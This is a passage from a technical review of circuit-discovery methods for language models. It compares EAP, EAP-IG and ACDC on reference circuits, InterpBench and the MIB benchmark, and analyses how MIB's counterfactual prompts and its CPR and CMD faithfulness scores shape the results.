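Syed and colleagues tested edge attribution patching (EAP) on IOI, Greater-Than and Docstring, using the same reference circuits. EAP had the largest area under the curve on two of the tasks, and ACDC with the KL divergence had the largest on the third. Since EAP is also much faster, they concluded that it outperformed all previous methods.

EAP separated the IOI circuit's edges from other edges quite well at the extremes of its scores. Only six edges outside the reference circuit had scores beyond ±0.25. Within the circuit, edges from the name movers, the heads that copy the right name to the output, had mostly negative scores, which in Syed and colleagues' convention means that ablating the edge hurts performance on the task. Scores for edges from several earlier groups of heads centred on zero. The area under the curve doesn't show this difference because it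 weights all reference edges equally.

Later researchers kept using these three tasks, though three are few for a general ranking of methods. In *Efficient Automated Circuit Discovery in Transformers Using Contextual Decomposition*, Hsu, Zhou and colleagues (2024) introduced a method that splits each activation into a part that comes from a chosen source and a remainder, and follows both through the network. It recovered the attention heads of the hand-found circuits with an average area of 0.97 across the three tasks, higher than ACDC and EAP. They also compared faithfulness, and reported that their circuits could match the full model with fewer nodes than the other methods' circuits.

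### How good the reference circuits are

The original studies mostly described circuits as diagrams of groups of heads, so Conmy and colleagues had to turn the diagrams into lists of edges. For IOI, they connected every head in one group to every head in the next wherever the diagram had an arrow, which probably added edges the model doesn't use. For Greater-Than, the original circuit included all the earlier connections into the queries of certain heads. These would have made up more than half of the edges, so Conmy and colleagues kept only those from early MLP blocks.

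The Docstring circuit was the least tested of the three. The researchers who proposed it had no software for removing single edges, so they had never run the 37-edge version that became the reference. When Conmy and colleagues ran it, the average logit difference between right and wrong completions was −1.6, compared with 0.48 for the full model, so the reference circuit tended to get the task wrong. ACDC found a larger circuit, with 258 edges, that had a logit difference of 0.58 and was much closer to the full model in KL divergence. Most of that circuit's edges would count as mistakes when scored against the reference.

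A circuit found by hand can also produce different reference answers depending on how researchers treat MLP blocks. The original IOI study left these blocks in place and did not examine them. Conmy and colleagues included all the connections between MLP blocks and the circuit's heads, whereas Hanna and colleagues excluded MLP blocks when they scored methods against the IOI circuit.

The comparison may also favour ACDC, because researchers found these circuits through the same kind of patching experiments that ACDC automates. If patching systematically misses a component, such as one of two interchangeable heads, both the reference circuit and ACDC could miss it, and a method that found it would score lower for including it.

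### Overlap without faithfulness

Hanna and colleagues objected that a circuit can share most of its parts with the reference and still not do the task. If a hypothetical circuit were a single path of ten edges from input to output, a method that found nine of them would recover 90% of the circuit, but no information would get through.

In an extreme example from IOI, the smallest EAP circuit that contained at least 90% of the hand-found circuit's nodes had a faithfulness of 0%, meaning it kept none of the model's preference for the right name. The corresponding circuit for Greater-Than had a faithfulness of 51%. The 90% threshold counts only shared nodes, so a circuit can meet it by including the right heads without the right connections between them.

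Hanna and colleagues instead compared methods by faithfulness, running EAP, EAP-IG and exact activation patching on six tasks in GPT-2 Small. Three of the tasks had appeared in earlier circuit studies. Because measuring faithfulness doesn't require a reference circuit, they could also add new tasks.

| Task | Example prompt | Expected continuation | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | a sentence about Mary and John that ends "John gave a bottle of milk to" | "Mary" | a third name replaces the second "John" |
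| Greater-Than | "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" | a number above 41 | the start year ends in 01 |
| Gender-Bias | "The nurse said that" | "she", if the model is biased | "man" replaces "nurse" |
| Capital–Country | "Tirana, the capital of" | "Albania" | another capital |
| Subject-verb agreement | "The keys on the cabinet" | a plural verb, such as "are" | "key" replaces "keys" |
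| Hypernymy | "diamonds, and other" | "gems" or "gemstones" | an example from another category |

EAP-IG matched or beat EAP on most of these tasks. On Greater-Than it led by about 0.1 in faithfulness for small circuits, and on Capital–Country by at least 0.2 at every size. But on IOI both methods levelled off at about 0.6, while exact patching quickly passed 0.8. Hanna and colleagues also compared EAP and EAP-IG in two larger models, GPT-2 XL and Pythia-2.8B, and EAP-IG again did better wherever the difference was clear.

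On the agreement task, EAP's circuit was completely unfaithful until it had 1,000 edges, apparently because it lacked one edge, from the input embeddings to the first MLP block. At about 250 edges, EAP's circuit overlapped more with the circuit from exact patching than EAP-IG's did, but EAP-IG's was far more faithful.

Hanna and colleagues also compared circuits for different tasks. For each task, they took the smallest circuit that reached 85% faithfulness and ran it on the other tasks. They added three related tasks, including a Greater-Than version with prices and one with number sequences, so that some circuits would work on more than one task. Across all pairs of tasks, node overlap and faithfulness had a correlation of 0.86. Much of this correlation comes from easy cases, since circuits that share almost nothing rarely work on each other's tasks.

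Intermediate levels of overlap between two circuits were poor predictors of how faithful each circuit was on the other's task. The circuits for Hypernymy and Capital–Country had a node overlap of 0.58 (shared nodes divided by all distinct nodes in the two circuits). The Hypernymy circuit had a faithfulness of 0.61 on Capital–Country, but the Capital–Country circuit had only 0.2 on Hypernymy. Overlap is the same in both directions, so it can't predict both numbers. The share of one circuit's nodes or edges that appears in the other does depend on direction, but it overestimated the similarity of several other pairs.

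This is a good reason not to treat overlap as a substitute for faithfulness, but a faithful circuit can still be incomplete, as the original IOI study showed. On Hypernymy, EAP-IG with KL divergence reached full faithfulness at 2,000 edges, while exact patching did not. Hanna and colleagues took this partly as a warning that the circuit might have left out important heads that hurt performance.

They suggest that overlap could instead measure whether a circuit has all the parts that matter (its completeness), but only if the reference is complete. They also propose weighting each edge by its importance, so that missing the edge into the first MLP block would lower the score more than missing a trivial one. This would require researchers to publish importance scores for the edges in their circuits.

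### Training a known circuit into a transformer

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) checked the hand-found IOI circuit in GPT-2 Small by replacing one node's output at a time. Replacing the output of some heads outside the circuit changed the model's answer more often than replacing that of some heads inside it. Replacing the first MLP block's output changed the answer 99.9% of the time, although the study that found the circuit had not examined that block. *InterpBench* therefore introduced models whose circuits could be specified in advance.

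Tracr produces models with known circuits, but most of their weights and activations are zero, unlike those of normally trained models. A method that works on Tracr models may be relying on this sparsity, which real models lack. Gupta and colleagues instead trained new transformers to implement the circuits from Tracr's models.

Their starting point was interchange intervention training, which uses two models. The high-level model H is the known circuit, and the low-level model L is the transformer in training. Researchers assign each variable V in H to particular components of L. They then pick two inputs, a base b and a source s, and run both models on b while giving V, and the components assigned to it, the values they have on s. The training loss is the difference between

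H(b, with V from s) and L(b, with V's components from s)

If this difference is small for every V, the assigned components play the role that the circuit gives them. But the method never tests the unassigned components, which may also affect the output.

Suppose the circuit computes 3x + 2. In an invented low-level model, the assigned component outputs 3x + 2, and two unassigned components output x and −x, which cancel out. With a base of 1 and a source of 4, replacing the assigned component's output with its value on the source gives 14 + 1 − 1 = 14, as in the high-level model, so the loss is zero. But replacing the output x in the same way gives 5 + 4 − 1 = 8 instead of the correct 5, so a component outside the supposed circuit affects the result.

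Strict interchange intervention training (SIIT) adds a loss for this case. It takes an unassigned component U and penalises the difference between

the right answer for b and L(b, with U from s)

A third loss penalizes the transformer for wrong answers when nobody intervenes. Training continued until the models passed all the intervention tests on held-out inputs. In most of the models that Gupta and colleagues evaluated, replacing a component outside the circuit almost never changed the output, and in no model did it change the output more than 9% of the time. Models trained without the strictness loss often had components outside the circuit with large effects.

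InterpBench has 86 of these models, each for one task. For 85 of them, the circuit comes from a Tracr program, such as one that removes repeated tokens or checks whether a word has an odd number of letters. The other model performs IOI using a simplified three-step circuit that detects the repeated name, passes on its position, and raises the score of every other name. This model has six layers with four heads each.

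SIIT models have weights much closer to those of ordinarily trained models than Tracr models do. Gupta and colleagues ran ACDC on all three kinds of model and measured how accuracy changed with the threshold. Across five tasks, the pattern in ordinarily trained models had a correlation of 0.80 with the pattern in SIIT models and 0.57 with the pattern in Tracr models.

The known circuit is less certain when many components change at once. When Gupta and colleagues replaced every node outside the circuit with its average, half of the 14 classification models kept at least 90% accuracy, but the worst fell to 63%. On one of the two numerical tasks, no output stayed within the allowed error of 0.05, although 84% were within 0.25. Gupta and colleagues attribute these results to the unusual activations that such a large intervention produces. Another possible cause is that two outside components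 could each compensate when the other is replaced, which the strictness loss could miss because it tested only one at a time. To discourage this kind of backup, training for most of the models added later replaced a random half of the outside components together.

### How the methods did on InterpBench

Gupta and colleagues compared five methods on 16 of the Tracr-based models. For each pair of methods, they tested whether the AUROC values differed and estimated the probability that a randomly drawn value from one method would be higher than one from the other, counting ties as half.

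| Compared with ACDC | p-value | Estimated chance that ACDC scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| EAP | 0.00006 | 0.91 |
| Subnetwork Probing, nodes | 0.0004 | 0.74 |
| Subnetwork Probing, edges | 0.028 | 0.54 |
| EAP-IG | 0.099 | 0.56 |

ACDC did better overall than every method except EAP-IG, for which the significance test was inconclusive. Gupta and colleagues take this to mean that EAP-IG is as good as ACDC here, but 16 results are too few to establish that. ACDC's estimated advantage over EAP-IG is slightly larger than its advantage over Subnetwork Probing on edges, which was statistically significant.

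EAP came last, although it had beaten ACDC on two of the three tasks with hand-found circuits. Gupta and colleagues found very small gradients in the models, possibly because training had continued until the models were perfect. Integrated gradients address this problem, and EAP-IG, which uses them, did well. EAP's poor result may therefore reflect how these models were trained more than how EAP would perform on an ordinary language model.

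### MIB's model with a built-in circuit

Mueller and colleagues included a similar test in MIB. They trained a model to perform IOI with a known circuit and used AUROC to score each method's ranking of the edges.

| Method | Ablation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG-activations | counterfactual | 0.81 |
| EAP | mean | 0.78 |
| EAP | learned value | 0.77 |
| Uniform gradient sampling | counterfactual | 0.74 |
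| EAP | counterfactual | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG-inputs | counterfactual | 0.71 |
| Information flow routes | none | 0.71 |
| Node attribution patching with integrated gradients | counterfactual | 0.62 |
| Random scores | none | 0.44 |
| Node attribution patching | counterfactual | 0.30 |
| Exact edge patching | counterfactual | 0.28 |

Random scores would average 0.5 over many attempts but got 0.44 here, which suggests that gaps of a few hundredths mean little. The table is not enough to establish, for example, whether EAP is better than EAP-IG-inputs. It also covers only one model and one task.

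The result for exact edge patching is much harder to attribute to chance. Its AUROC of 0.28 means the method usually ranked an edge outside the circuit above one inside it. EAP only estimates the effects that exact patching measures, yet it scored 0.73.

Mueller and colleagues offer two explanations for exact patching's uneven results, that they ran it on fewer examples and that it tests each edge separately. These don't fully account for this score. Too few examples should make the ranking noisier and push the score towards 0.5, not far below it. Testing edges separately could produce a systematic error, for instance by giving interchangeable edges a score of 0, but EAP also scores edges separately. Something else about this model, or about how its edges interact, may be responsible.

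For EAP, mean and learned ablation did slightly better than counterfactual ablation, whereas counterfactual ablation gave the best circuits on MIB's ordinary language models. Mueller and colleagues had expected this advantage because MIB also uses counterfactual ablation to measure faithfulness. Computing AUROC requires no ablation, which removes the advantage. The differences in AUROC are small, but they fit the idea that part of counterfactual ablation's lead comes from the way MIB scores circuits.

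### What a built-in circuit can test

A method can fail on an artificial model for reasons that don't apply to an ordinary one. In MIB, exact edge patching did worse than random scores on the model with a built-in circuit, but found the circuits that best matched GPT-2 Small on IOI. This counts against the argument by Gupta and colleagues that InterpBench is a worst-case test, because a method that fails on such small, simple models won't give faithful results on large ones. EAP's failure on InterpBench likewise seems to depend on unusually small gradients.

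Success on InterpBench may not carry over to language models either. Each InterpBench model performs one task, while a language model uses the same components for many. SIIT also trains components outside the circuit to have no effect, so these models may have fewer backup components and less overlap between mechanisms than a model trained on text. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that their results may not represent larger models.

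When a model has a built-in circuit, researchers can check completeness directly. They can list the edges a method missed and see whether those edges belong to one step of the algorithm or carry a particular kind of signal. They can't do this for the IOI circuit that exact patching finds in GPT-2 Small, however closely that circuit matches the model's output.

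## How MIB's tasks and counterfactual prompts are built

MIB uses one model with a built-in circuit and four ordinary language models: GPT-2 Small (117 million parameters), Qwen-2.5 (0.5 billion), Gemma-2 (2 billion) and Llama-3.1 (8 billion). It scores circuits in the four ordinary models by their faithfulness under counterfactual ablation, so the choice of prompts and counterfactuals determines much of what a circuit must contain to score well.

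### The prompts

The IOI prompts follow the scheme that Wang and colleagues introduced. A published version of the data has ten sentence templates, with slots for names, a place and an object. The fillers produce some odd sentences, such as one in which Luke hands over a sink as he and Rod leave a station. Every name is a single token in all of MIB's models, according to *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025), a report on a competition that used MIB.

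The arithmetic prompts are addition and subtraction problems with numbers of up to two digits, such as "What is the sum of 13 and 25?". The addition set has 34,400 training prompts, but only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99 exist, so many pairs must occur more than once, presumably in different wordings. The subtraction set is about half as large, perhaps because it leaves out problems with negative answers, which would need an extra token for the minus sign.

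Multiple-choice question answering (MCQA) uses simple questions about colours. One prompt states that a box is brown, asks what colour a box is, and offers gray, black, white and brown as options A to D. The model has to output "D". Wiegreffe and colleagues designed such questions to contain the answer, so that they separate the ability to answer in a multiple-choice format from knowledge of the subject. MIB's questions extend an earlier dataset, *copycolors mcqa*, which includes questions with ten options. One of its prompts begins "A school bus is yellow. What color is a school bus?", which a model could also answer from what it learned about school buses in training.

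The AI2 Reasoning Challenge (ARC) consists of school science questions with four options. MIB treats its Easy and Challenge subsets as separate tasks because model accuracy differs greatly between them. The questions share no sentence template, only a layout in which the labelled options follow the question.

Researchers find circuits on the training prompts and tune their methods on the validation prompts. Arad and colleagues give these sizes:

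| Task | Training | Validation | Public test | Private test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Addition | 34,400 | 4,920 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Subtraction | 17,400 | 2,484 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| MCQA | 110 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| ARC Easy | 2,251 | 570 | 1,188 | 1,188 |
| ARC Challenge | 1,119 | 299 | 586 | 586 |

MCQA has by far the fewest prompts. If scores vary equally from prompt to prompt, chance variation in an average over 50 prompts is about 4.5 times as large as in an average over 1,000. A small gap between two methods is therefore weaker evidence of a real difference on MCQA than on IOI.

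### The counterfactual is part of the task

Mueller and colleagues state that the choice of counterfactual largely defines the task. A circuit that fully explained why the model outputs "John" on the Nick and John prompt would include the parts that process English and register that a name should come next. Counterfactual ablation can't reveal signals that are the same on the original and counterfactual prompts, so it tests only why the model outputs "John" rather than "Nick".

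All four models process text from left to right, so an activation at one token depends only on that token and the ones before it. The Nick and John prompt and its counterfactual are identical until the second "Nick", so every activation before that point is exactly the same in both runs. A circuit can therefore leave out everything the model does before the second "Nick" without losing faithfulness, and only what a component does from that token onwards can justify including it.

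The same original prompt can also have several counterfactuals, each of which tests something different. MIB's IOI data includes eight for each prompt. The circuit track uses the one with a third name, which researchers call ABC because its three names are all different. The others are useful for MIB's second track, in which researchers look for where a model stores a particular variable, such as the position of the right name. The table shows ABC and three other changes, applied to the Nick and John prompt with the middle of the sentence left out. The remaining four counterfactuals combine those three other changes.

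| Change | Counterfactual prompt | Right answer |
|---|---|---|
| A third name gives the object (ABC) | After Nick and John …, Bob offered a nail to | none |
| The other person gives the object | After Nick and John …, John offered a nail to | Nick |
| The first two names trade places | After John and Nick …, Nick offered a nail to | John |
| New names throughout | After Max and Carl …, Max offered a nail to | Carl |

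Suppose that one component in a model signals where the repeated name first appeared, and another signals which name it is. On the original prompt, their signals amount to "first name" and "Nick". Swapping the first two names changes them to "second name" and "Nick". Patching the position component from this counterfactual makes the model less likely to answer John, the second name in the original, so the component looks important. Patching the name component has no effect, because its signal is the same in both runs. Replacing all the names reverses these results, because the signals become "first name" and "Max", and only the name component's signal has changed. On the ABC prompt no name is repeated, so both signals change and either component can show up in the circuit.

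ABC prompts raise a problem for the metric. Arad and colleagues define the logit difference as a contrast between the right answers to the original and counterfactual prompts. If John gives the nail in the counterfactual, the right answer is "Nick". But if Bob gives it, he could be giving it to either John or Nick. The data lists two choices with each IOI prompt, the two names in the first clause, so the metric for ABC prompts presumably contrasts "John" with "Nick", even though neither is correct on the counterfactual.

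Arad and colleagues also describe patching in the circuit track as pushing the model towards the opposite answer, but an ABC prompt only removes the reason to prefer "John". In the invented example from the beginning, the logit difference was 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the ABC prompt. If John gave the nail instead, it would be around −4. Components outside the circuit would then favour "Nick", and a small circuit would have to outweigh them. With ABC, the ablated components favour neither name, so a small circuit can more easily keep the right preference.

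For arithmetic, the counterfactual is a problem with different numbers. In an invented example, the original prompt asks for the sum of 13 and 25 and the counterfactual asks for the sum of 41 and 25, so the contrast is between 38 and 66. The words "What is the sum of" come before the numbers and are the same in both prompts, so the circuit can leave out whatever the model does at those words to represent the operation as addition. Later components that carry this information forward also tend to produce similar signals in both runs. A faithful addition circuit therefore explains why the model arrives at one sum rather than another, but it may omit the parts that make the model add rather than subtract. To find those parts, researchers would need a counterfactual with the same numbers and a different operation.

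### What may drop out of the science questions

ARC's counterfactuals keep the question and the options and change only the order of the options or the letters that label them. A circuit found with these counterfactuals may not show how a model answers science questions, even though ARC's name suggests that it should. The MCQA data includes counterfactuals of the same kind.

One invented example is the question "Which of these gives off its own light?", with the options A. the Moon, B. the Sun, C. a mirror and D. a window. The correct label is B. If the Sun and the window swap places, the correct label becomes D. If the options keep their positions but get new letters, the correct label might become Q. In both cases the correct answer is still the Sun, and the model needs the same scientific fact to find it.

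The question comes before the options, so the activations at its tokens are identical in both runs. If the model recalls facts about light while processing the question, none of that work affects the score. What happens to the rest of the work depends on where and how the model does it:

| What a component does | Options trade places | Labels change |
|---|---|---|
| Processes the question before any option appears | drops out | drops out |
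| Marks the Sun as correct at the tokens where it appears | can matter | may drop out |
| Signals "the Sun" at the end of the prompt, before the model looks up its label | may drop out | may drop out |
| Signals the position of the right option | can matter | may drop out |
| Copies the label of the right option to the output | can matter | can matter |

A component that marks the right option produces its signal at B on the original prompt. If the counterfactual prompt moves the Sun to D, the signal moves too, so ablating the component can change the answer. If only the letters change, the signal stays in the same position, and ablation may have no effect. Changing the letters therefore tests less of the model's science knowledge than changing the order does.

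Some of these components could still enter the circuit even though they have little to do with the right answer. A component's output usually changes at least slightly when its context changes, even if its role stays the same. Options in ARC also vary in length, so swapping a long option with a short one shifts the tokens between them, and patching then pairs the activation at one word with that at an unrelated word.

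A faithful ARC circuit could therefore consist largely of components that find an option and output its label. The counterfactual doesn't change the question, so its signals still contain the scientific knowledge and would supply it to the circuit. MCQA requires much the same of the model, except that the fact it needs is in the prompt. The overlap between the two tasks' circuits has to be measured, but these counterfactuals do little to help methods find the parts that differ.

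A more direct test of the science would keep the options and labels but change the question so that a different option was correct. If the question were "Which of these reflects a clear image?", the right answer would be C, the mirror, and the contrast between B and C would depend on what the model has learned about light. Someone would have to write a suitable second question for each set of options, preferably one of the same length, which is much more work than rearranging existing options.

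Every method faces the same contrast, so the comparison is fair in that sense. But the method that scores best on ARC may simply be the best at finding components that select labels, and it could be worse than its rivals at finding components that retrieve facts. The contrast also puts information flow routes at a disadvantage. That method ignores the counterfactual, so it may include components that work out the scientific answer, and these don't raise its MIB score if their signals are the same in both runs.

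### The eleven pairs of models and tasks

MIB doesn't test every model on every task. Its metric compares the logits of two possible next tokens, so each answer has to be a single token. The names in IOI and the labels in multiple-choice questions are single tokens, but numbers often aren't. Llama-3.1 represents any number of up to three digits as one token, while Qwen-2.5 and Gemma-2 split numbers into separate digits. In Qwen-2.5, 38 is a "3" followed by an "8", so if the counterfactual answer were 36, both answers would start with the same token and the logit difference would always be 0. Llama-3.1 is the only model with arithmetic in the circuit track.

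Each prompt also needs a counterfactual that changes the relevant feature and leaves the rest alone. Such a counterfactual is easy to write for a sentence containing a name or for a list of options. It would be much harder to write for a request to summarise an article, which has no single correct next token and no obvious way to change just one feature. The format thus favours short prompts with one definite answer.

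The remaining filter is accuracy. Arad and colleagues, like Mueller and colleagues before them, focus on combinations of model and task in which the model answers at least 75% of the prompts correctly. Guessing on a four-option question would give 25%. The filter makes sense for a benchmark about how models perform tasks, since a model that mostly guesses may have no mechanism for the task. It also limits the harder tasks to the larger models.

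| Task | GPT-2 Small | Qwen-2.5 | Gemma-2 | Llama-3.1 | Pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | yes | yes | yes | yes | 4 |
| Arithmetic | no | no | no | yes | 1 |
| MCQA | no | yes | yes | yes | 3 |
| ARC Easy | no | no | yes | yes | 2 |
| ARC Challenge | no | no | no | yes | 1 |

This leaves 11 pairs, counting addition and subtraction together because the published results average them. In six of the 11, the model has to output an answer label. Those six would make up 55% of a plain average over all pairs, IOI 36% and arithmetic 9%.

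The gaps also make it hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the model. GPT-2 Small is tested only on IOI. If a method does well in that setting and badly on ARC Challenge in Llama-3.1, the cause could be the harder task or the model, which is almost 70 times larger. Full comparisons are possible only across the four models on IOI and across the tasks in Llama-3.1.

New methods don't have to be tested on all 11 pairs either. The competition was part of BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, and its call for submissions, *Shared Task* (2025), accepted entries that covered only some of the tasks and as few as two models. Three teams entered the circuit track. In the results that Arad and colleagues published, one team's method has scores for nine pairs, and the other two teams' methods have scores for only three each. The evidence for these last methods is closer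 to that in the earlier papers, which used one or two tasks, than the size of the suite would suggest.

### Protection against narrow results

Mueller and colleagues chose the tasks with some of these concerns in mind. They included IOI and arithmetic because they could draw on extensive earlier research, and MCQA and ARC because few researchers had looked for circuits in them. This reduces the risk that a method scores best merely because its inventors developed it on the same examples. But the two less familiar tasks share an answer format and a kind of counterfactual, so they may add less variety than their subjects suggest.

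They also warn against hill-climbing on narrow distributions, which means repeatedly adjusting a method to raise its score on a limited set of prompts. The warning may influence how researchers use the benchmark, but the private test sets are a more practical safeguard. Researchers can download the training, validation and public test prompts, but they have to upload their circuits or edge scores for the organisers to evaluate on the private prompts. BlackboxNLP allows two submissions a week. Without a limit, someone could upload hundreds of slightly different circuits and keep the best, which would fit the circuit to the private prompts without seeing them.

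The private IOI prompts contain names and objects that don't occur in the public training or test sets. A circuit discovery method can select edges that matter mainly for the names it was given. For example, an MLP block might respond strongly to "John" and hardly at all to most other names. Testing with new names would expose a circuit that relies on that block. Mueller and colleagues also mention unseen templates, which would test whether a circuit depends on particular wordings, but Arad and colleagues mention only the new names and objects.

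Even with new wordings, the prompts still name two people in the first clause and repeat one of them in the second. A circuit that does well on them may not show how the model handles other variations, such as the extra mention of the indirect object that Wang and colleagues tried.

For the other tasks, the separation between training and test prompts appears to be weaker. According to the history of mib-bench's *arithmetic_addition* dataset on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, its maintainers reduced the test set to 1,000 randomly selected examples. A random selection shows whether a circuit works on other problems of the same kind, but not whether it works on larger numbers or problems posed in an unfamiliar way.

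MIB's private ARC questions are probably not secret. ARC's original test sets have 2,376 Easy and 1,172 Challenge questions, and MIB's public and private test sets add up to these totals. Anyone could apparently recover the private half by downloading ARC and removing the questions in MIB's public half. The upload system would still hide the exact counterfactuals, but a researcher could come close to tuning a circuit on the private test set.

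MIB also fixes the counterfactual for every prompt in advance, so two methods can't get different scores merely because they use different replacement signals. But the private test then uses the same kind of contrast that researchers used to find the circuit. An IOI circuit that works with ABC prompts might fail if the first two names traded places, and an ARC circuit might fail if the question changed and the options stayed the same, but neither failure would lower the circuit's score.

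## How a set of circuits becomes one score

MIB tests a discovery method's circuits at ten sizes. It measures how much of the model's behaviour the circuit preserves at each size, then combines the ten results into one score.

### The faithfulness formula

For a circuit C in a model N, faithfulness is

f = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

Here m is the logit difference, averaged over the test prompts. m(N) is its value for the intact model, and m(C) is its value when everything outside the circuit carries counterfactual signals. m(∅) is the value for an empty circuit. Every edge then carries its counterfactual signal, so the model gives the same output as it would on the counterfactual prompt. The denominator is therefore the full effect of switching from one prompt to the other, and f is the share of it that the circuit preserves. (Arad and colleagues write the logit difference with the wrong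 answer first, but the change of sign cancels out.)

In the invented example with Nick and John, the logit difference was 4 on the original prompt and 0 on the counterfactual. A circuit with a logit difference of 3 has a faithfulness of 3/4. If John gave the nail in the counterfactual, m(∅) might be −4 instead. A circuit with a logit difference of 0 would then have a faithfulness of (0 + 4)/(4 + 4) = 0.5, although it gives both names the same logit. The same value of f can describe different behaviour, depending on the counterfactual.

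Faithfulness can also exceed 1 or fall below 0. With the original counterfactual, a circuit that leaves out heads that lower the right name's logit might have a logit difference of 5, which gives f = 1.25. A circuit that keeps those heads but omits most of the heads that raise it might have a logit difference of −1, which gives f = −0.25.

Faithfulness, f, also depends on its denominator, the full effect. Raising a circuit's logit difference by 0.5 adds 0.125 to f if the full effect is 4, but 0.5 if the full effect is 1. A method can therefore score higher on one task than another partly because the model's own preference is weaker there. Mueller and colleagues say they included a model with a built-in circuit because faithfulness has no clear lower or upper bound.

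Because the formula compares averages, errors on different prompts can cancel out. Suppose the full model has a logit difference of 4 on every prompt, and a circuit has a difference of 8 on half of them and 0 on the rest. The circuit's average is also 4, so f = 1, even though the circuit doesn't match the model on any prompt.

### Why MIB has two metrics

Mueller and colleagues point out that researchers use "faithfulness" for two goals. Some want the part of the model that performs the task well, while others want the smallest part that reproduces the model's behaviour, including its failures. A circuit with f = 1.25 is better than one with f = 1 for the first goal and worse for the second.

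MIB therefore has a separate metric for each goal. CPR, short for integrated circuit performance ratio, serves the first, and CMD, short for integrated circuit-model distance, serves the second:

CPR = ∫₀¹ f(Cₖ) dk

CMD = ∫₀¹ |1 − f(Cₖ)| dk

Cₖ is the circuit a method finds when it may keep a fraction k of the model's edges. CPR is the area under the curve of faithfulness against circuit size, so higher is better. CMD is the area between that curve and a horizontal line at 1, so 0 is best. Arad and colleagues suggest CMD for explaining the whole algorithm behind a behaviour, which may be undesirable.

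If faithfulness f never exceeds 1, its distance from 1 is 1 − f, so CMD equals 1 − CPR and the two metrics contain the same information about a given series of circuits. They provide different information only when a circuit's faithfulness exceeds 1, which raises both CPR and CMD.

The two metrics usually score different circuits, since MIB ranks edges by signed score for CPR and by absolute score for CMD. In *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025) introduced GIM, a gradient method that did much better than EAP-IG on CPR but only about as well on CMD. They suggest that GIM is particularly good at telling helpful edges from harmful ones, a difference that is lost in the absolute scores used for CMD.

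They also object that a method can get a worse CMD for finding components that work against the right answer. Suppose a model's helpful edges contribute 6 to the logit difference and its harmful edges contribute −2, for a total of 4. If the effects add up, a circuit with half of the helpful contribution has a logit difference of 3 and is 0.25 away from perfect faithfulness. Adding all the harmful edges lowers the logit difference to 1 and increases the distance to 0.75, even though those edges contribute to the model's behavior. The distance shrinks again only when the circuit includes more of the helpful edges.

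### From ten circuits to two numbers

The integrals cover every circuit size from 0% to 100% of the edges, but Mueller and colleagues measure faithfulness at only ten sizes, from 0.1% to 100%. Researchers can submit either the circuits themselves or one file of edge scores, from which the organisers build a circuit of each size. BlackboxNLP asks for nine circuits, because the tenth is the full model.

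Mueller and colleagues use the trapezoidal rule, joining the ten points with straight lines and adding up the areas. Each circuit's weight is therefore half the distance between its two neighbours on the size axis. The circuit with 50% of the edges has neighbours at 20% and 100%, so its weight is (1 − 0.2)/2 = 0.4. A point at either end has only one neighbour, so its weight is half the distance to that neighbour.

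The table applies this to an invented method.

| Share of edges | Faithfulness | Weight | Contribution to CPR | Contribution to CMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.1 | 0.0005 | 0.000 | 0.000 |
| 0.2% | 0.2 | 0.002 | 0.000 | 0.002 |
| 0.5% | 0.3 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.003 |
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.0075 | 0.004 | 0.004 |
| 2% | 0.7 | 0.02 | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| 5% | 0.9 | 0.04 | 0.036 | 0.004 |
| 10% | 1.1 | 0.075 | 0.083 | 0.008 |
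| 20% | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.240 | 0.040 |
| 50% | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.440 | 0.040 |
| 100% | 1.0 | 0.25 | 0.250 | 0.000 |

Before rounding, the contributions add up to a CPR of 1.068 and a CMD of 0.106. The approximation makes this method's CMD slightly worse than it should be. Between 5% and 10% of the edges, faithfulness rises from 0.9 to 1.1, so it must pass through 1, where the circuit matches the model. The trapezoidal rule uses only the two endpoints, which are both 0.1 away from 1, so it treats the whole interval as 0.1 away. *Query Circuits* notes that testing more circuits makes the estimate more precise.

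 (*Query Circuits* (2025) is a paper on finding circuits for individual prompts rather than whole tasks.)

### How little the small circuits count

Circuit sizes above 20% of the edges take up 80% of the axis, while sizes below 5% take up 5% of it. Half of the ten circuits have at most 2% of the edges, but together they account for 3.4% of the weight.

Suppose the invented method improved so that all five of these circuits had a faithfulness of 0.9. It would then recover most of the behaviour with a thousandth of the model's edges instead of a twentieth. Its CPR would rise from 1.068 to 1.079, and its CMD would fall from 0.106 to 0.095. Raising the faithfulness of the 50% circuit from 1.1 to 1.2 would add 0.04 to CPR, more than three times as much as improving all five small circuits.

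This is awkward because researchers usually want circuits small enough to study. In GPT-2 Small, a circuit with 5% of the edges has about 1,600, and one with 20% has about 6,500. The version of the hand-found IOI circuit that Conmy and colleagues used as a reference has 1,041 edges, about 3% of the total. A method that recovered a circuit of that size perfectly could score almost no higher than one that needed twice as many edges.

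*Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak et al., 2026) makes the same criticism, with an example from Qwen3-1.7B on subject-verb agreement. One series of circuits recovered the behaviour from the smallest sizes onwards. Another had no faithfulness until it included about 1% of the model's components, and then it overshot the full model. The second series still had the higher CPR (1.01 against 0.94) and a slightly better CMD (0.05 against 0.06).

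They propose the circuit recognition score (CRS), which averages faithfulness over a logarithmic size axis and counts any value above 1 as 1. The range from 0.1% to 0.2% then covers as much of the axis as the range from 50% to 100%, so MIB's ten sizes get nearly equal weights. The early series had the higher CRS, 0.76 to 0.59. For the hypothetical method in the table, improving the five small circuits would raise CRS from 0.67 to 0.94.

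A drawback of a logarithmic axis is that it never reaches zero, so researchers have to choose where it starts. Adding a circuit with 0.01% of the edges would hardly affect CPR but could change CRS considerably.

### What a random circuit scores

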